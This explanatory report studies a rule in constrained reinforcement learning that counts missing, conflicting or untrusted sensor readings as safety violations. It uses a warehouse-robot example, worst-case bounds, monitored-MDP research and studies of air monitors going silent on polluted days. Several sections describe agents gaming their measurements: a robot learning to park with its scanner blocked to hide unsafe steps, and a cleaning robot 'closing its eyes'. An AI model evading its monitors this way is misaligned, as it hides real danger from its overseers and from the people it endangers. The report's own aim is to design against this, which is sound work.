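# Counting missing, conflicting and untrusted sensor readings as safety violations in constrained reinforcement learning

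## What does it mean to charge a sensor fault as a safety violation?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine, called the agent, by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, that grades the result, and it gradually shifts towards actions that bring in more reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the safety cost, which grades how unsafe each step was, and limits how much of this cost the agent may accumulate. A simulation computes the safety cost exactly, but a real machine has to measure it with instruments, which can fail. A cable may come loose, a lens may get dirty, or two detectors may give different distances to the same person. The training program still needs a safety cost for that step, and one option is to record a violation, as though the agent had done something unsafe. Because the agent learns from the recorded cost, this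 choice affects its behaviour as well as the records.

### The budget and the multiplier

The usual mathematical form is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. A Markov decision process describes a task by its states, the actions open to the agent, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. A CMDP adds a cost cₜ for each step t and a cost budget d. The agent follows a policy, a rule that picks actions from states, perhaps with some randomness. The problem is to find the policy that does this:

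maximise E[Σ rₜ] subject to E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d

The sums run over one episode, meaning one complete run of the task, and E stands for the average over many episodes. (Many papers also give later steps less weight. Nothing here depends on that.)

A designer can directly state a budget of unsafe steps per episode. The alternative is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every unsafe step. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue against this because nobody can work out before training which penalty will produce the level of safety they want. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing.

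The Lagrangian method then finds the penalty during training. It gives cost a weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier, and the agent maximises

E[Σ rₜ] − λ(E[Σ cₜ] − d)

While λ stays fixed, the term λd is a constant, so the agent faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which each step pays rₜ − λcₜ. After each batch of episodes the training program compares the average episode cost in that batch, C, with the budget:

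λ ← max(0, λ + α(C − d))

Here α is a small step size. A batch that exceeds the budget raises λ, and a batch that stays under it lowers λ, though never below zero. Kushwaha and colleagues describe λ as the price of violating the constraint.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that λ responds late because it adds up past excesses, so cost overshoots the budget and then oscillates around it during training. Their remedy also lets λ respond to the current excess and to how fast it is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) addresses the same oscillation with a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. The plainer method is still a common baseline. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026), for example, uses it with C estimated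 from the episodes that have just finished.

For sensor faults, the source of C matters most. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022) found that a neural network's cost predictions were too biased for the agent to learn safe policies when λ was set from them. They instead used the cost incurred in each training episode. Anything the designer enters as cost then affects λ, whether a person was in danger or a plug had come loose. Because a single λ multiplies every cost, a run of sensor faults also increases the penalty for going near people.

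The budget limits the average cost per episode, regardless of how the cost is spread across episodes. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* that such a limit treats rare severe events and frequent mild ones as equal. For example, four episodes with 25 unsafe steps each have the same average as three episodes with none and one with 100.

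### A warehouse robot

Suppose a robot carries goods through a warehouse where people also work. An episode lasts 1,000 steps. Each step the robot spends within two metres of a person counts as one safety violation, and the budget is an average of 25 violations per episode, or 2.5% of steps. A laser scanner on the robot and a camera above the aisles both measure the distance to the nearest person.

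The warehouse robot is invented, but its numbers come from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that Ray and colleagues introduced. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and each unsafe step counts as 1 toward a limit of 25, which Hogewind and colleagues call the standard budget. For the simpler robots, a batch holds 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes. If the warehouse robot averages 40 unsafe steps per episode over a batch and α is 0.01, λ rises by 0.15.

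Keeping within a safety budget can greatly reduce reward. Ray and colleagues compared PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, with a Lagrangian version of it across 18 environments. On scales where plain PPO scores 1.0, the Lagrangian version scored 0.026 for constraint violation and 0.24 for reward. These baselines date from 2019 and used hand-tuned settings, so the exact size of the trade-off means little today. The trade-off still matters to anyone planning to add charges for sensor faults, because every charge counts toward the same budget.

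Safety Gym provides a cost at every step, so there is never a missing one to fill in. The same is true of Hogewind and colleagues' experiments, although they note that most safe reinforcement learning neglects noisy or imprecise sensors. Their agent acts on camera images that show only part of its surroundings, while the training program still receives the simulator's cost. Limited observations and faulty cost measurements are separate problems. A single failed scanner can cause both, but the charging rule deals only with faulty cost measurements.

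### The charging rule

Write mₜ for the cost that the instruments measure at step t. The charged cost ĉₜ, which is what the learner receives, is

ĉₜ = mₜ if the reading is valid

ĉₜ = u if the reading is missing, conflicting or untrusted

The number u is the fault charge, and here u = 1 unless stated otherwise, so a step without a trustworthy reading counts as much as a step too close to a person. Statisticians call filling in a missing value "imputation", and this is pessimistic imputation because it fills in the worst value a step can have.

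The true cost cₜ has now dropped out of the training. The learner works to satisfy E[Σ ĉₜ] ≤ d, and the left-hand side splits into two parts:

(average measured cost on valid steps) + u × (average number of faulty steps)

The warehouse robot is allowed 25 violations per episode, and each faulty step counts as one. Ten faulty steps leave 15 for steps near people, and 25 leave none, even if the robot never goes near anyone.

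Three events trigger the charge. The simplest is sensor dropout, which occurs when a sensor delivers no valid reading during a step. (This is unrelated to the machine learning technique called dropout, which deliberately hides inputs during training.) A timer marks the reading as missing if no new message has arrived by the end of the step. Each message needs a time stamp or a counter, because otherwise a frozen scanner that keeps repeating "4 metres" would appear to be working.

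To detect conflicting readings, the training program needs a second instrument that measures the same distance. It subtracts one reading from the other and charges u if the gap exceeds a set tolerance. For example, it charges u if the scanner gives 1.5 metres, the camera gives 5 metres and the tolerance is half a metre. A gap that large means at least one instrument is wrong, but the program can't tell which. It also misses any fault that shifts both readings in the same way.

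A self-test is a check that an instrument runs on itself to detect faults its readings do not show. Every hundred steps, for example, the scanner might measure a small target at a fixed distance inside its own housing. If the measured distance is wrong, the test fails, and the program marks the scanner's readings as untrusted until a later test succeeds, even if they look normal. Some earlier readings may also be wrong, since the fault could have begun at any time after the last successful test.

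Charging a sensor fault as a safety violation changes a number in the training record but does not stop the robot, which carries on with whatever it was doing when the scanner failed. The robot's policy changes only at the next update, and once the designer ends training and freezes the policy, the charge has no further effect. An emergency stop cuts the motors immediately, during training or after it, whatever the policy, and need not add anything to the cost record. The agent may still learn from being stopped, because a stationary robot earns no reward for deliveries. But how much it learns depends on the value of those deliveries, not on how bad the designer considers moving without a reliable reading.

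Kushwaha and colleagues similarly distinguish a budget on average cost from a limit that must hold at every step, such as a maximum torque. Designers often enforce per-step limits with a mechanism outside the learner, for example a safety filter that corrects an action before it reaches the motors. The operators of a real warehouse would presumably want an emergency stop whether or not they charged sensor faults as safety violations.

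### Readings that are missing at random, and readings that are not

Whether u = 1 is too harsh depends on what was happening when no measurement was available. Statisticians make this distinction when they classify missing data.

Readings are missing at random if, among steps with the same recorded conditions (same aisle, same hour, same speed), the steps without a reading are no more dangerous than the steps with one. The gaps can still cluster, for example in aisle 7 if radio reception is poor there. As long as reception is unrelated to where people are standing, the valid readings from aisle 7 are a fair guide to the missing ones.

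Readings are "missing not at random" if the chance of a gap depends on the hidden value itself, even among steps that otherwise look alike. For example, a person who steps right up to the robot may cover the scanner's window. The scanner then fails because the person is close, so the valid readings come from the safer moments.

Suppose an episode has 40 dropouts and 960 valid readings, 24 of which show the robot too close to someone. If radio noise caused the dropouts, the 2.5% rate among valid readings should also hold for the hidden steps, so about one of the 40 was too close and the true cost is about 25. If people covering the scanner caused most of them, perhaps 30 of the 40 were too close, and the true cost is 54. The rule charges 24 + 40 = 64 in both cases, which overstates the true cost by about 39 in the first and 10 in the second. The designer can't tell the two cases apart from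 the cost record alone and needs outside knowledge, such as an engineer's account of how the scanner fails or footage from an independent camera that was running at the time.

### Where the rule comes from

Engineers have long treated a missing reading as danger, and in railway signalling the law requires it. *Design of control circuits on closed circuit principle*, a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires the closed circuit principle, with one exception, for all control circuits whose functioning affects the safety of train operation. Under this principle, current flows while conditions are safe, and if it stops, the signal changes to its most restrictive indication. A train on the track, a cut wire and a dead battery therefore all have the same effect. *Track circuit requirements*, in the same code, requires that when a rail is broken, the relay controlling the signal be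 in its de-energised position, or an equivalent device be in its most restrictive state.

The charging rule classifies a fault as unsafe, as fail-safe signalling does, but it does not stop the system. A signal at stop halts the train, which normally puts it in what the code's subpart on positive train control defines as a safe state, one in which a failed system cannot cause death, injury or damage. Charging u halts nothing, so it needs no safe state, but it also gives no protection on the step where the fault occurs. The charge can also affect later behavior. Fail-safe systems are subject to spurious trips, in which they act although there is no danger. A track relay cannot learn to avoid these trips, but an agent charged for every fault has an incentive to change its behavior to avoid the charges.

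The other precursor is pessimism about rewards that an agent cannot see. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks in which a separate monitor determines whether the agent sees each reward, and gives malfunctioning sensors as one reason it might not. If a reward stays hidden however often the agent tries, the paper's algorithm assumes the lowest value that reward could have. Applying the same pessimism to costs would be close to charging the highest possible cost for a missing reading.

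Their rule differs from the charging rule, though. Their algorithm is pessimistic only in situations where the agent has never observed the reward. After one valid observation, it estimates the reward from the observations it has. The charging rule enters u for every faulty step, even in an aisle where the scanner has worked ten thousand times. Their monitor is also truthful, meaning that it shows either the real reward or nothing. This covers dropouts, but not two conflicting instruments or a scanner that has failed its self-test, where a number arrives but may be false. Finally, their agent has no cost budget and no λ. There seems to be no published test of the charging rule in a learner that has both.

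## What goes wrong if missing readings are ignored?

The simplest alternative to counting a missing reading as a violation is to record no cost for it. A program that sums costs as they arrive may do this even if nobody chose it, because a missing reading adds nothing to the sum. A more careful designer might fill the gap with the average of the available readings. Either way, an episode that exceeds its safety budget can appear to stay within it.

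### One episode, three records

In this example, the warehouse robot from earlier has 1,000 steps per episode, a budget of 25 and, for now, only its laser scanner. In one episode it spends 40 steps within two metres of a person, so its true cost is 40. Thirty of those steps occur during a 100-step period when people crowd round to unload the robot and block the scanner's window. The other 900 steps have valid readings, and 10 of them are unsafe. The last column of the table shows the change in the multiplier λ if every episode in the batch is like this one and the step size α is 0.01.

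| Entered for each of the 100 blocked steps | Recorded cost | Within the budget? | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true cost, which the program doesn't know | 40 | No | +0.15 |
| 0 | 10 | Yes | −0.15 |
| The observed average, 10/900 | about 11 | Yes | −0.14 |
| 1 | 110 | No | +0.85 |

Counting missing readings as zeros lowers λ by the amount it should have risen, so training reduces the penalty for unsafe steps when the robot is already taking too many. Replacing missing readings with the average of the available ones hardly helps, because it applies the 1.1% rate of unsafe steps from the part of the episode where the scanner worked to a part where the rate was 30%.

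The errors have a simple general form. Let q be the share of steps without a reading, v the rate of unsafe steps among those with a reading, and h the rate among the hidden ones. The true rate is (1 − q)v + qh. Then, per step,

entering 0 understates the cost by qh

entering the average understates it by q(h − v)

entering 1 overstates it by q(1 − h)

If radio noise causes the gaps, hidden steps are unsafe as often as visible ones (h = v), so averaging over the visible steps is right, apart from chance variation. Recording missing readings as zero still gives too low a count. In the blocked-scanner episode, recording zero is off by 30 steps, averaging by 29, and counting every missing reading as a violation by 70. Counting them as violations is more accurate than recording zero only when more than half of the hidden steps are unsafe.

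The case for counting missing readings as violations therefore rests partly on the direction of the error, not on accuracy. Each missing reading counts as 1, the most any step can count, so if the valid readings are right, the recorded total never falls below the true one. However, λ rises more than five times as fast as it should, and the robot gives up deliveries to avoid danger that mostly wasn't there.

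A designer could try to improve the average by estimating the cost of a hidden step from the aisle, the hour and the robot's speed. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) studies a similar approach for rewards, in which agents learn to generalise from situations where they see the reward to situations where they don't. Such a model can correct for anything the program has recorded, but not for a person standing against the scanner's window if the valid readings contain no examples of that.

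### How a gap becomes a habit

So far the gap in the readings has been an accident, but the robot's own actions may also affect whether the scanner works. Suppose the robot sometimes parks with its scanner facing the people unloading it, who block it for 100 steps, and sometimes with its scanner facing the open aisle, where it works. Either way, 30 of the 100 steps are unsafe. Since λ multiplies the recorded cost, the agent loses 15 points at λ = 0.5 when it parks with a clear scanner. When it parks with a blocked one, it loses nothing if the program enters zeros for the missing readings, and about half a point if the program enters averages. The learning algorithm makes higher-scoring behaviour more frequent, so over many episodes the robot comes to park with its scanner blocked, even if the agent has no information about what a scanner is for.

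Under the charging rule, the robot loses 50 points on the blocked stretch and still loses 15 on the clear one, so the clear stretch becomes preferable. Even if the robot could block its scanner on exactly the 30 unsafe steps, it would gain nothing, because it loses as many points for a hidden step as for a visible violation.

Counting missing readings as zero also makes the multiplier λ weaken the penalty for unsafe steps. When the recorded cost falls below the budget of 25, λ falls too, and unsafe steps that the scanner records can increase until the recorded cost reaches 25. With 30 more unsafe steps hidden, the true cost would then be 55, more than twice the budget, while the record shows exact compliance. Filling the gaps with the observed average also understates the cost, because hiding unsafe steps lowers that average.

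None of this happens if the agent can't influence which readings go missing. If radio noise affects every aisle equally, for example, the agent can't lose more readings by choosing one aisle over another. A robot that also steers by the scanner makes fewer deliveries when the scanner is blocked, so it will favour a blocked scanner only where the reduction in recorded violations outweighs the lost deliveries.

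*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any messes and might close its eyes. The robot has no direct measure of whether the office is clean, so the designer rewards it for what it perceives, which it can change without cleaning. The paper points out that capping the reward wouldn't stop the robot from closing its eyes. Combining several measures might be harder to exploit, though one behaviour could still corrupt them all. This was a thought experiment, so it isn't evidence of how often the problem happens. The paper also allowed that such problems might not occur in the relatively simple systems of its time, or that designers could correct them without much harm.

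*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) also uses the example of a cleaning robot. In that setting, a stand-in for the true reward is hackable exactly when the two rank some pair of options in opposite orders. The true reward is 1 for cleaning the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen. A simplified stand-in leads the robot to clean the attic and bedroom, for a total of 2.5, rather than the kitchen alone.

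Recorded safety cost can also rank policies in the wrong order. Suppose a careful policy has 20 unsafe steps, all visible, and the careless policy has 40, of which 30 are hidden. If missing readings count as zero, the careful policy records a cost of 20 and the careless one 10. If they are filled in with averages, the costs are 20 and 11, so both methods rank the careless policy as safer. Counting each missing reading as a violation gives the right order, 20 against 110, because the careless policy has 100 missing readings. But this method can also misrank policies. A policy with 5 visible unsafe steps and 40 harmless radio dropouts records a cost of 45, so it looks worse than the careful policy even though it is safer.

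Research on rewards that an agent can't always see distinguishes "nothing happened" from "nobody saw" by giving them different symbols. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a framework in which a hidden reward appears as ⊥, which is not a number, but still counts towards the agent's true total. Kazemipour and colleagues compare this to a supervisor leaving the room, after which the agent no longer learns its reward but still has the same task. They require a monitor to be truthful, which rules out one that returns 0 whatever the real reward is. A program that enters zero for every blocked step behaves like that monitor while the scanner is blocked.

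Leaving rewards unobserved can be harmless in this framework. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives an example where an agent can press a button to turn monitoring on, but incurs a small penalty for as long as it is on. Once the agent has learned where the reward is, its best policy is to collect it with monitoring off, because it receives the reward whether or not it observes it. In contrast, a learner with a Lagrange multiplier optimises the recorded cost rather than the true cost, so if the recorded cost is wrong, the policy will be wrong too.

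### Air monitors that miss the worst days

The best field evidence on this incentive comes from air pollution monitoring, where people operate the instruments. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits outdoor pollutants, while state and local agencies run most of the monitors that determine whether a county meets those limits. A county that fails faces expensive requirements, including emission limits on its existing factories. The EPA ignores days without a reading and typically lets each monitor miss up to 25% of its scheduled data per quarter, although some other US emissions rules penalize gaps. For a limit on average pollution, ignoring a day has the same effect as assuming it matched the average of the days with readings, so the EPA's practice corresponds to the robot's averaging rule.

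Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, asked whether agencies take advantage of this. Skipping readings only on dirty days helps a polluted county because it lowers the average. In many states, the agency that runs the monitors also forecasts pollution, so it knows in advance which days are likely to be dirty. Switching a monitor off for months would not help, because the EPA needs only 11 days of fine-particle readings in a quarter to find a violation.

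Their paper sets out the incentive in a small model. An agency pays a cost c for each reading, a fine that grows with the number of violations it reports, and a penalty that grows with the number of missing days. It always reports its clean days before any dirty ones. It reports every dirty day only if

penalty for the first missing day ≥ c + fine for the last violation

If the first few missing readings carry no penalty, an agency with violations to hide can always do better by withholding some readings. The robot faces nearly the same choice when it could hide an unsafe step. The penalty is λu for a missing reading, where u is the fault charge, and λ for a recorded violation.

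Mu and colleagues tested for such behaviour using public pollution alerts, which local agencies issue when they forecast unhealthy air. For each monitor, they calculated the capture rate, the share of scheduled days that produced a reading. They compared the rate over the seven days centred on an alert with the rate over days 11 to 30 before and after it. If gaps are unrelated to expected pollution, the two rates should be about equal.

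The study began with a monitor on the roof of a firehouse in Jersey City, New Jersey. The monitor stopped for 13 days in September 2013, its longest gap in a decade, just as lane closures at the George Washington Bridge caused huge traffic jams. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction, and the study does not try to establish the cause. It looks at 21 alerts between 2007 and 2014. The monitor's capture rate was usually 88%, but it was 10 percentage points lower in the week around an alert and 28 points lower on the alert day itself.

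With only 21 alerts, 28 points amounts to about six extra missing days, so the researchers tested whether the change could be due to chance. They replaced the real alert dates with 21 random dates and measured the change in the week around them, repeating this 5,000 times. The change was as large as the real one in 1.4% of the draws.

They then ran the same test on 1,359 monitors in 167 counties, with data from 2004 to 2015. About 5% of the monitors should pass the usual significance threshold by chance, but 11.7% (about 159) did, and the excess came from monitors whose capture rate fell around alerts. After a stricter correction for running so many tests, 5.2% (about 71) were still significant. The other monitors had a flat capture rate on average, so the drop is limited to a minority of monitors, whatever its cause.

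The flagged monitors were also concentrated, with 60% of them in fourteen metropolitan areas. The test flagged 23 of 86 monitors in the Phoenix area, compared with 2 of 51 around Philadelphia. Monitors in counties that had ever failed the federal standards were 6.6 percentage points more likely to be flagged than monitors elsewhere.

Mu and colleagues estimated fine-particle pollution on missing days from other monitors within 20 miles, which was possible for 38.6% of those days. On days when a monitor worked, the estimates explained 81% of the variation in its readings. At the flagged monitors, high-pollution days were more common among the missing days than the observed ones. About 23% of the missing days would have exceeded 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the level of the annual standard, and 2.7% would have exceeded the daily standard of 35. The annual standard applies to the average,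 so a single day above 15 doesn't violate it, but leaving that day out lowers the average. A model that uses satellite data covered every missing day and gave nearly the same pattern. At the other monitors, pollution levels were similar on missing and observed days.

Two EPA specialists who were shown the results suggested that local agencies may simply be taking monitors offline for maintenance so that they will be ready for a coming pollution episode. Mu and colleagues reply that this doesn't fit the data, because the monitors were offline during the peaks they were supposedly being prepared for. This is a fair objection if the maintenance was well planned, but a weaker one if it was badly timed. The regional clusters don't settle the question either, since agencies in one region could share a poor maintenance routine as easily as a wish to hide pollution. The link with past violations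 favours the strategic explanation, but this correlation doesn't establish intent.

Equipment failure in bad conditions seems a less likely explanation for the missing readings. The approved fine-particle monitors can measure concentrations up to at least 200 micrograms per cubic metre, and over 99% of the daily readings were below 100. Machine-learning models that used the weather to predict which days would lack a reading did no better than always predicting that a reading would be present.

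If a monitor is off on dirty days, its record understates pollution whether the operator was cheating or changing a filter. These figures come from the May 2022 revision of the working paper; Mu and colleagues published the final version in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in May 2026.

### Gaps that follow a timetable

Some gaps are deliberate. To save money, the EPA lets many sites measure particles only one day in six, and it publishes the dates a year ahead, so anyone who pollutes can choose to do it on unmonitored days. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to compare the two kinds of days. Around sites on this schedule, the air held 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days than on unmonitored ones, which is about as large as the difference between weekdays and weekends.

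The gap was over 7% when a county's recent pollution had come close to the federal limit, and almost zero when the same county's air had recently been good. It disappeared after a monitor was retired, and there was no gap around sites that measured every day. Since little apart from the monitoring itself changes every sixth day, this is stronger evidence of a deliberate response than the alert study. Zou also found that cities were 10% more likely to issue a public air-quality warning on a monitored day, which suggests that local governments were involved in the response.

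A robot could face the same arrangement if its scanner took a reading only every sixth step to save power. If the agent could tell which steps those were, it could learn to keep a safe distance on them and move too close on the others. Counting missing readings as violations would not help, because about 833 of the 1,000 steps would have no reading however the robot behaved. These violations would exceed the budget many times over without distinguishing one policy from another. Counting them works only against gaps that the agent can cause. For gaps that it can only predict, the designer would do better to measure at random moments and scale up the result. The EPA chose a fixed cycle partly because a random one would have cost more to administer.

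Counting missing readings as violations also does not catch false ones. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026), a study of pollution control in China, looks at monitoring firms that won contracts from the local governments whose air they monitored. Reported fine-particle pollution fell by 6% after such contracts, while satellite measures showed no change, a discrepancy that could arise without any missing readings.

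### From agencies to agents

The bias applies to robots as well as air monitors, because it comes from the arithmetic and doesn't depend on who or what caused the gaps. The incentive also applies to robots if the agent can take an action that affects the instrument.

The share of monitors that Mu and colleagues flagged could be far too high or far too low as a guide to trained agents. An official knows what the monitor is for, has a forecast to plan by, and may fear an investigation or think it wrong to switch the monitor off. A trained agent starts with none of this. It has to come across a blocked scanner by chance before it can learn to prefer one, and in many designs that can't happen. But once it has found one, it gets feedback in every episode, and nothing restrains it except the numbers in its training record.

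One test seems to be missing from the literature, though it would take few resources to run. A researcher could take a simulated task with a safety budget and a known true cost, give the agent an action that blanks the cost reading, and train it with missing readings counted in turn as zero, as the average reading, and as safety violations.

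## What does assuming the worst guarantee?

If the readings that do arrive can be trusted, counting every missing reading as a violation ensures that the recorded cost is never lower than the true cost. Any upper bound proved for the recorded cost therefore also holds for the true cost.

### A bound on the true cost

The proof needs two assumptions. The first is that every reading the program accepts as valid is true, so mₜ = cₜ on those steps. The second is that the fault charge u is at least cₘₐₓ, the highest cost a single step can have. Then, at every step,

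valid reading: ĉₜ = mₜ = cₜ

faulty reading: ĉₜ = u ≥ cₘₐₓ ≥ cₜ

In both cases ĉₜ ≥ cₜ. Adding up the steps of an episode and averaging over episodes preserves the inequality, so for any policy that keeps its charged cost within the budget,

E[Σ cₜ] ≤ E[Σ ĉₜ] ≤ d

and the policy's true cost is within the budget as well.

The proof holds regardless of why the readings went missing, whether from radio noise, a person leaning on the scanner, or an agent that has learned to block it. The inequality also holds within each episode, so if the charged cost stays at or below 25 in 95% of episodes, the true cost does so in at least 95% of them. This helps a designer who worries about rare, very bad episodes.

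The first assumption is slightly stronger than necessary, because a valid reading may overstate the cost without harming the bound. The second requires a known maximum cost. For the warehouse robot, the maximum is 1 by definition, because each step counts as either 0 or 1. If the cost were the force of a collision, the designer would have to work out a maximum from something like the robot's weight and top speed. Counting hidden steps at less than the maximum loses the guarantee unless the designer knows more about them, because the readings alone can't rule out that all of them were unsafe.

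The bound applies to a policy's long-run average, which training can only estimate. Suppose the charged cost varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 15. The average of a 30-episode batch then has a standard error of about 2.7, so a policy with a long-run average of 27 could easily average 24 in one batch and appear to meet the budget. The bound also doesn't guarantee that training will find a policy within the budget, or that the robot will be safe before then.

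The reverse does not hold, because harmless dropouts also count toward the budget. A policy with 15 unsafe steps and 12 harmless dropouts has a charged cost of 27, so the rule rejects it even though its true cost is well within the budget. The rule accepts only some of the safe policies, and the best of those may deliver far fewer goods than the best safe policy. If harmless dropouts alone use up the budget, the rule may accept no policy at all.

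### Problems that look the same to the agent

Research on monitored Markov decision processes (Mon-MDPs), the source of the ⊥ symbol for a hidden reward, applies worst-case reasoning to an agent that must also learn what it can observe. A Mon-MDP joins two decision processes, an environment and a monitor. The environment has the usual states, actions and rewards. The monitor has its own states, such as on, off or low on battery, and its own actions, such as pressing a button to ask for feedback. Its reward is often negative because monitoring uses resources.

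At each step the agent picks one action for the environment and one for the monitor. The monitor's next state can depend on both, so a robot can affect its monitor just by driving out of range. The environment then generates a reward rᵉ, and the monitor either passes it on or shows ⊥, which means the reward is hidden. The agent's task is to maximise the total of rᵉ + rᵐ, where rᵐ is the monitor's reward. This total includes rᵉ even on steps where the agent can't see it.

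Parisi and colleagues illustrate this with a household robot that spills water while its owner is out. A Mon-MDP counts the spill when it happens, so the robot gains nothing by avoiding the monitor or damaging sensors. If the spill were instead modeled as harmless until the owner came home and found a wet floor, the reward at that moment would depend on events hours earlier, which the state would have to record.

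Sometimes a reward stays hidden whatever the agent does, so many different problems look identical to it. Kazemipour and colleagues define the set of all Mon-MDPs that have the same states, actions, transition probabilities and monitor, and differ only in the rewards the agent can never observe. If the agent can observe every reward under some condition, the set contains only the real problem, which they call solvable. Otherwise the set may be infinite, and more experience won't shrink it. In the extreme case, which Mohammedalamen and Bowling call hopeless, every policy is the best one for some problem in the set. This happens, for example, when the agent never sees any reward.

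Kazemipour and colleagues then choose the worst problem in the set, where every never-observable reward has its lowest possible value. The minimax-optimal policy is the best policy for that problem. In their example, there is a snake to the agent's right, some gold bars above it, and something it will never see to its left, which could be a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. An agent following the minimax-optimal policy goes up to the gold, even if the treasure is on the left.

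This gives a guarantee for the same reason as the bound on cost. The true rewards are at least as high as those in the worst problem, so every policy earns at least as much in reality as it does in the worst problem. The minimax-optimal policy has the highest guaranteed reward.

### Translating the worst case into costs

Kazemipour and colleagues define all of this for rewards, without a safety budget. This report extrapolates from their definitions to costs, so what follows is not one of their results. With costs, the worst problem is the one where every never-observable cost equals cₘₐₓ. A policy that stays within the budget in that problem stays within it in every problem in the set, including the real one. Among those policies, the designer wants the one with the most reward.

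The charging rule is stricter than this translated rule. Suppose the robot spends 100 steps in an aisle where the scanner works 95% of the time, and 1% of the valid readings show it too close to someone. An agent that follows the translated rule estimates the aisle's violation rate from the valid readings alone, which gives 1 violation per 100 steps. The charging rule counts 0.95 violations for the valid steps and 5 for the others, a total of 5.95. The two rules agree only where a valid reading never arrives.

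If radio noise causes the gaps, the true cost is about 1, and the charging rule's estimate of 5.95 is nearly six times too high. If the scanner fails only when someone covers it, the true cost is 5.95, so the charging rule is exactly right and the estimate from valid readings is far too low. The rule's extra severity therefore protects against readings that are missing not at random, even in an aisle where the scanner nearly always works.

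### Why pessimism needs a separate search

To follow the minimax policy, an agent has to know which rewards it can never observe, and it can learn this only by trying. Many learning algorithms explore through optimism, overrating whatever they have rarely tried. *Beyond Optimism: Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) uses an example to explain why this fails. A corridor has a small coin near the agent at one end and a large coin at the other, and the agent sees a coin's value only if it has first pressed a monitoring button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent rates both coins equally highly, so it skips the button and takes the near one. Because it sees no reward, it never corrects its estimate and keeps taking the small coin.

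Kazemipour and colleagues start from an optimistic algorithm called MBIE-EB (model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus). It builds a model of the task from experience and adds a bonus to each estimated reward, proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state. The agent follows the best plan under these inflated rewards, so it visits unfamiliar states until the bonuses there have shrunk. Their extension, Monitored MBIE-EB, makes three changes.

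The first is to keep separate bonuses for the environment's reward, the monitor's reward and the transitions between states. For the environment's reward, N counts only the tries on which the agent saw the reward. But if a reward can never be observed, its count stays at zero, so its bonus never shrinks and the agent keeps going back for it.

The second change removes that attraction by assuming the lowest possible value until the agent first observes the reward. But the agent then avoids rewards that are merely hard to observe, as well as those it can never observe. It might permanently avoid an excellent option because its first few tries all returned ⊥.

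The third change therefore separates searching from performing. In "optimize" episodes the agent follows the pessimistic model. In "observe" episodes it follows a different model, which pays it for seeing rewards it has never seen. After n failed attempts to observe a particular reward, the main part of this payment is

1 − e^(−β/n)

where β is a constant that sets how cautious the estimate is. The formula gives the highest chance of success that is still plausible after n failures. With β = 3, chosen here for illustration, it is 0.95 after one failure, 0.26 after ten and 0.03 after a hundred, so the agent gradually gives up. In the experiments, the number of observe episodes grows with the logarithm of the total number of episodes. With natural logarithms that would be about 7 in the first thousand and 14 in the first million, though the researchers tuned the base for each task.

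Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the algorithm falls short of the minimax-optimal return by more than a chosen margin ε on only a limited number of steps. Apart from logarithmic factors, the limit grows in proportion to

|S| |A| H / (ε³ (1 − γ)⁵ ρ)

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is the longest possible episode, γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, and ρ is the smallest non-zero probability of observing a reward. At γ = 0.99, the value in their experiments, the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁵ alone is ten billion, so the formula is no use for predicting training time. It does show the effect of poor monitoring, since halving ρ doubles the limit. They also prove, for a simpler kind of problem, that essentially no algorithm can avoid this dependence on 1/ρ.

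If a monitor reveals a reward on 5% of tries, an agent has a 36% chance of never seeing it in 20 tries. Even after 100 failures in a row, the agent can't be certain that the reward is unobservable rather than rarely observable.

Observe episodes would be harder to justify when the unmeasured outcome is a safety cost. They deliberately send the agent where nobody has measured the outcome. With a real robot, that could mean driving repeatedly down an aisle where the scanner doesn't work and people may be standing. The theorem limits the number of such mistakes but doesn't prevent them. A designer could run these episodes in an empty warehouse or in simulation, but a simulated scanner would have to fail in the same places as the real one.

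### Tests in small grid worlds

The main test of pessimism is a grid task called Bottleneck. The agent earns 1 for stopping at a treasure chest and 0.1 for stopping at some gold bars, and loses 10 at a snake. It also loses 10 on some other squares, but the monitor never shows this penalty. A button switches the monitor on and off, and the agent loses 0.2 for each step with the monitor on. The minimax-optimal policy takes the shortest route to the treasure that avoids the snake and the squares with hidden penalties, and turns the monitor off if it was on at the start.

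Averaged over 30 runs, Monitored MBIE-EB learned this policy. Directed-E², the comparison algorithm from the paper with the coins and the button, kept entering the unobservable squares. It starts with random guesses about rewards and corrects a guess only when it observes the reward, so its guesses about never-observable squares never change. Kazemipour and colleagues note that Directed-E² would also reach the right policy eventually if its initial guesses were pessimistic. Its failure is therefore stronger evidence for pessimism than for the rest of their algorithm.

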